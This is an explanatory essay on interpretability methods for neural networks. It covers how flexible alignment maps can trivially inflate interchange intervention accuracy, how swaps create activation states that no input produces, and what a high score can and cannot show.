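DAS can only rotate a vector before swapping part of it, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows other transformations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if researchers can transform a vector in any reversible way, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform it back. They call the transformation an alignment map.

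The adding network from 2021 that ignores its partial sum shows the danger. Its hidden units are u₁ = i + j, u₂ = i + j + k and u₃ = k, its output is u₂, and swaps refuted the hypothesis that the network adds i + j to k in a later step. But suppose we first change the coordinates to

a = u₁

c = u₃

r = u₂ − u₁ − u₃

We convert back to the hidden units by setting u₂ to r + a + c. On the base (1, 2, 3), a and c are both 3 and r is 0. If we swap in a = 9 from the source (4, 5, 6) and convert back, the hidden units become (9, 12, 3). The output is then 12, as the refuted hypothesis predicts, and all million pairs now pass.

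The network hasn't changed and still ignores u₁. The alignment map adds a and c when we convert the coordinates back, so the score depends on a step that the map performs, not the network. The map is linear because it uses only addition and subtraction, but it isn't a rotation. A short calculation shows that no rotation of the three units passes on every pair.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. Given a network and any algorithm for its task, an alignment map with perfect IIA exists if:

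1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same vector at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one vector that later layers turn into it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. If a hidden vector identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that vector. After the swap, the map can produce a hidden vector that later layers will turn into the counterfactual label. The network's ordinary computation then constrains the result very little.

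The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for some models in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map, or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

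### What flexible maps find in untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tested what training can find on the hierarchical equality task, using networks with 16 neurons per layer. They compared groups of whole neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps made of small reversible networks. IIA for the two relations fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, as in the original DAS experiments, but stayed near 100 percent in every layer with non-linear maps. A flexible enough map can still recover and swap the relations in the third layer, although the drop with rotations had seemed to show that the network had already combined them by then.

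The most complex map gave an IIA above 80 percent even in a network with random weights. Rotations had not raised IIA above chance in small random networks, so the extra flexibility makes a large difference.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences with two names, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. Only models with at least 160 million weights learned the task. Non-linear maps gave a perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task, though less accurately than before training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because its fifth assumption is that the network solves the task.

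The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. The best rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and neared perfect only at the end of training.

Most of these experiments used new test pairs, so the maps had not merely memorised individual pairs. But when the training and test sentences used entirely different names, IIA on the test set was low. A test set that only recombines familiar names can therefore miss this failure. A similar failure appeared in the Alpaca study with new kinds of prompt.

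All three kinds of map also failed in one important case, the identity of the first object, where IIA stayed near 50 percent. Further experiments suggested that the network contained this information but the map was too small to use it. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every algorithm will score well in practice.

### What justifies a rotation?

If researchers allow only rotations, a high IIA is informative again, because many alignments fail. In the three-unit adding network, for example, no rotation makes the refuted hypothesis pass the test. The practical response to the theorem is therefore to limit the maps before running the test and to report the score as evidence relative to those maps. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason. They add that replacing part of a vector with a projection keeps the size of the change comparable to that of ordinary swaps.

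However, the limit still needs a justification, and the usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in directions or subspaces. This is somewhat plausible because a layer begins by multiplying its input by weights, so it can read a direction in a single step. A complicated non-linear map, by contrast, may perform a computation that would take the network several layers, or one that the network never performs.

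This supports using simple maps, but it doesn't prove that all variables are represented linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts aren't. Allowing any linear map can also be too permissive. In the three-unit network, a linear map that wasn't a rotation was enough to make the wrong hypothesis pass.

The results for Pythia seem to favour rotations because their IIA tracked the model's ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a higher score.

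Researchers had the same argument about probes, and one response was to train a control probe on random labels, as in the MoNLI study. For swaps, researchers can train the same map on an untrained network, compare simple and complex maps, and test on names or templates absent from training. These checks can reveal when a high score depends too much on the map rather than the network, but none of them identifies the correct family of maps.

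The argument does not apply to a whole-vector swap at a site chosen in advance, because such a swap uses no learned map. For example, a flexible transformation cannot explain why whole-vector swaps succeed in Qwen-2.5.

### States that no input produces

A value copied from a real run may not occur naturally alongside the values around it. In the network that copies x, every input produces a hidden vector of the form (x, 0, x). Copying h₃ from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs produce, but this is guaranteed only for the inserted value, not for the vector that contains it.

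*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this divergence and presents evidence that various common interventions cause it. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, which can activate hidden pathways or dormant behaviours.

Which directions a swap changes matters more than how far the resulting vector is from natural ones. The swap at h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 units from the nearest natural vector, (3, 0, 3), and leaves the dormant unit at 0. Swapping the direction between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.4 units from the nearest natural vector, (2, 0, 2), but activates the dormant unit.

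In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues projected the output of the layer-8 MLP onto the direction that most shifts attention between the two names. Before the swap, this projection barely depended on the order of the names. Afterwards, the dependence was strong and reversed. The swap had therefore given the MLP a role that it doesn't have on ordinary sentences.

Divergence can also make a correct hypothesis fail, but it is sometimes harmless. The first adding network had units h₁ = x + y, h₂ = z and h₃ = y + z, and its output was h₁ + h₂. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (8, 9, 6), swapping h₁ gives the unit values (17, 3, 5). No digits produce these values, because x would have to be 15. The network still correctly answers 20, because h₃ has no effect on the output.

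Now give the network one more unit and add it to the output:

d = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 9)

On real inputs, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ equals x, which never exceeds 9, so d is always 0 and all thousand answers stay the same. After the swap, d is 6 and the output is 26 instead of 20. The extra unit becomes active for 16.5 percent of pairs, so the IIA at h₁ falls from 100 to 83.5 percent.

These failures refute the claim that the network would add h₁ and h₂ whatever partial sum we put into h₁, but not the claim that it adds them on every real input. The 2025 study likewise concludes that the same divergence can be harmless for some causal claims and damaging for others.

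According to the paper's theoretical results, any divergence outside the null space of the network's layers is potentially pernicious. This makes the advice to use the residual stream less reassuring. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 in GPT-2 small and found no direction that all later components ignore. Swapping there avoids the MLP's large null space, but any divergence can then affect a later component.

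Swapping whole vectors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The vector swapped in at one token is natural, while the vectors at the other tokens still come from the base input. Later attention may then combine values that never occur together in any text. Sometimes this is the purpose of the test, as when the researchers in the belief study created mismatched marks.

As a remedy, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes adding a penalty while learning the intervention. The intervention must then produce the right label and also keep the altered activations close to natural ones along the dimensions that have causal effects. In the paper's experiments, this reduced both harmless and pernicious divergence. But the method has worked only in a narrow set of simple settings, and it doesn't specifically target pernicious divergence. The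 paper also offers no general way to tell which kind has occurred, though it describes a sufficiently large set of test interventions as adequate for many practical purposes.

A penalty that removed every unnatural state would also limit what researchers can test. The disputed failures of the adding network occur on combinations that its inputs can't produce. Excluding those combinations would be reasonable for a claim about ordinary inputs, but it would also remove the evidence about how the network behaves outside ordinary inputs.

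### Correct outputs from the wrong structure

IIA compares only final outputs, not the algorithm's variables, the mechanisms that compute them, or the graph that connects them. Muratore and Mathis use this fact to simplify the method, but it also limits what a high score can prove.

On multiple-choice questions, for example, swapping the position variable doesn't test how the model found the right option. The model might compare each option with the question or eliminate the wrong ones, and the counterfactual labels would be the same either way.

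On the *MIB* tasks, Muratore and Mathis's method performs about as well as supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. If researchers can reach the same score without specifying how the model finds the right option, the score is not evidence for any particular account of that step.

A high-level model can contain a variable that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the adding algorithm also records whether x + y is even, but never uses this to compute the output. Swapping this variable never changes the counterfactual label, so any inert site passes every test for it, even if the network never computes the sum's parity. Requiring impactful pairs exposes the problem, because this variable has none.

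Multi-source swaps address part of the objection by testing whether variables work together, and recursive interchanges can reveal a missing link between two steps. But these tests still compare outputs, so they can't distinguish algorithms that agree on every swap researchers run. They also don't solve the problem of flexible maps, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers swaps at several sites and values taken from runs that were themselves intervened on. If the maps are unrestricted, the wrong algorithm can get a perfect score on all of these tests.

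Adding sources can also make divergence worse, because each source may contribute a value that never occurs with the others. A network that fails a three-source swap may lack the proposed structure, or it may respond unusually to a combination that no input produces. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing failures on combinations that some input produces with failures on combinations that no input produces.

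### Where the two sides agree

Defenders of IIA acknowledge limits on what even a perfect score shows. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100 percent makes the high-level model a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. Chang and colleagues say that a high IIA doesn't by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. Critics such as Sutter and colleagues accept that restricting the maps avoids the triviality they proved, but they want a better reason for doing so.

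Both sides also treat a low score as evidence against the particular alignment that researchers tested. When the site is fixed and no map is learned, a low score shows fairly directly that the proposed swap doesn't have the predicted effect. A low score with a learned map may instead mean that the search failed, as it apparently did for the identity of the first object in the equality network.
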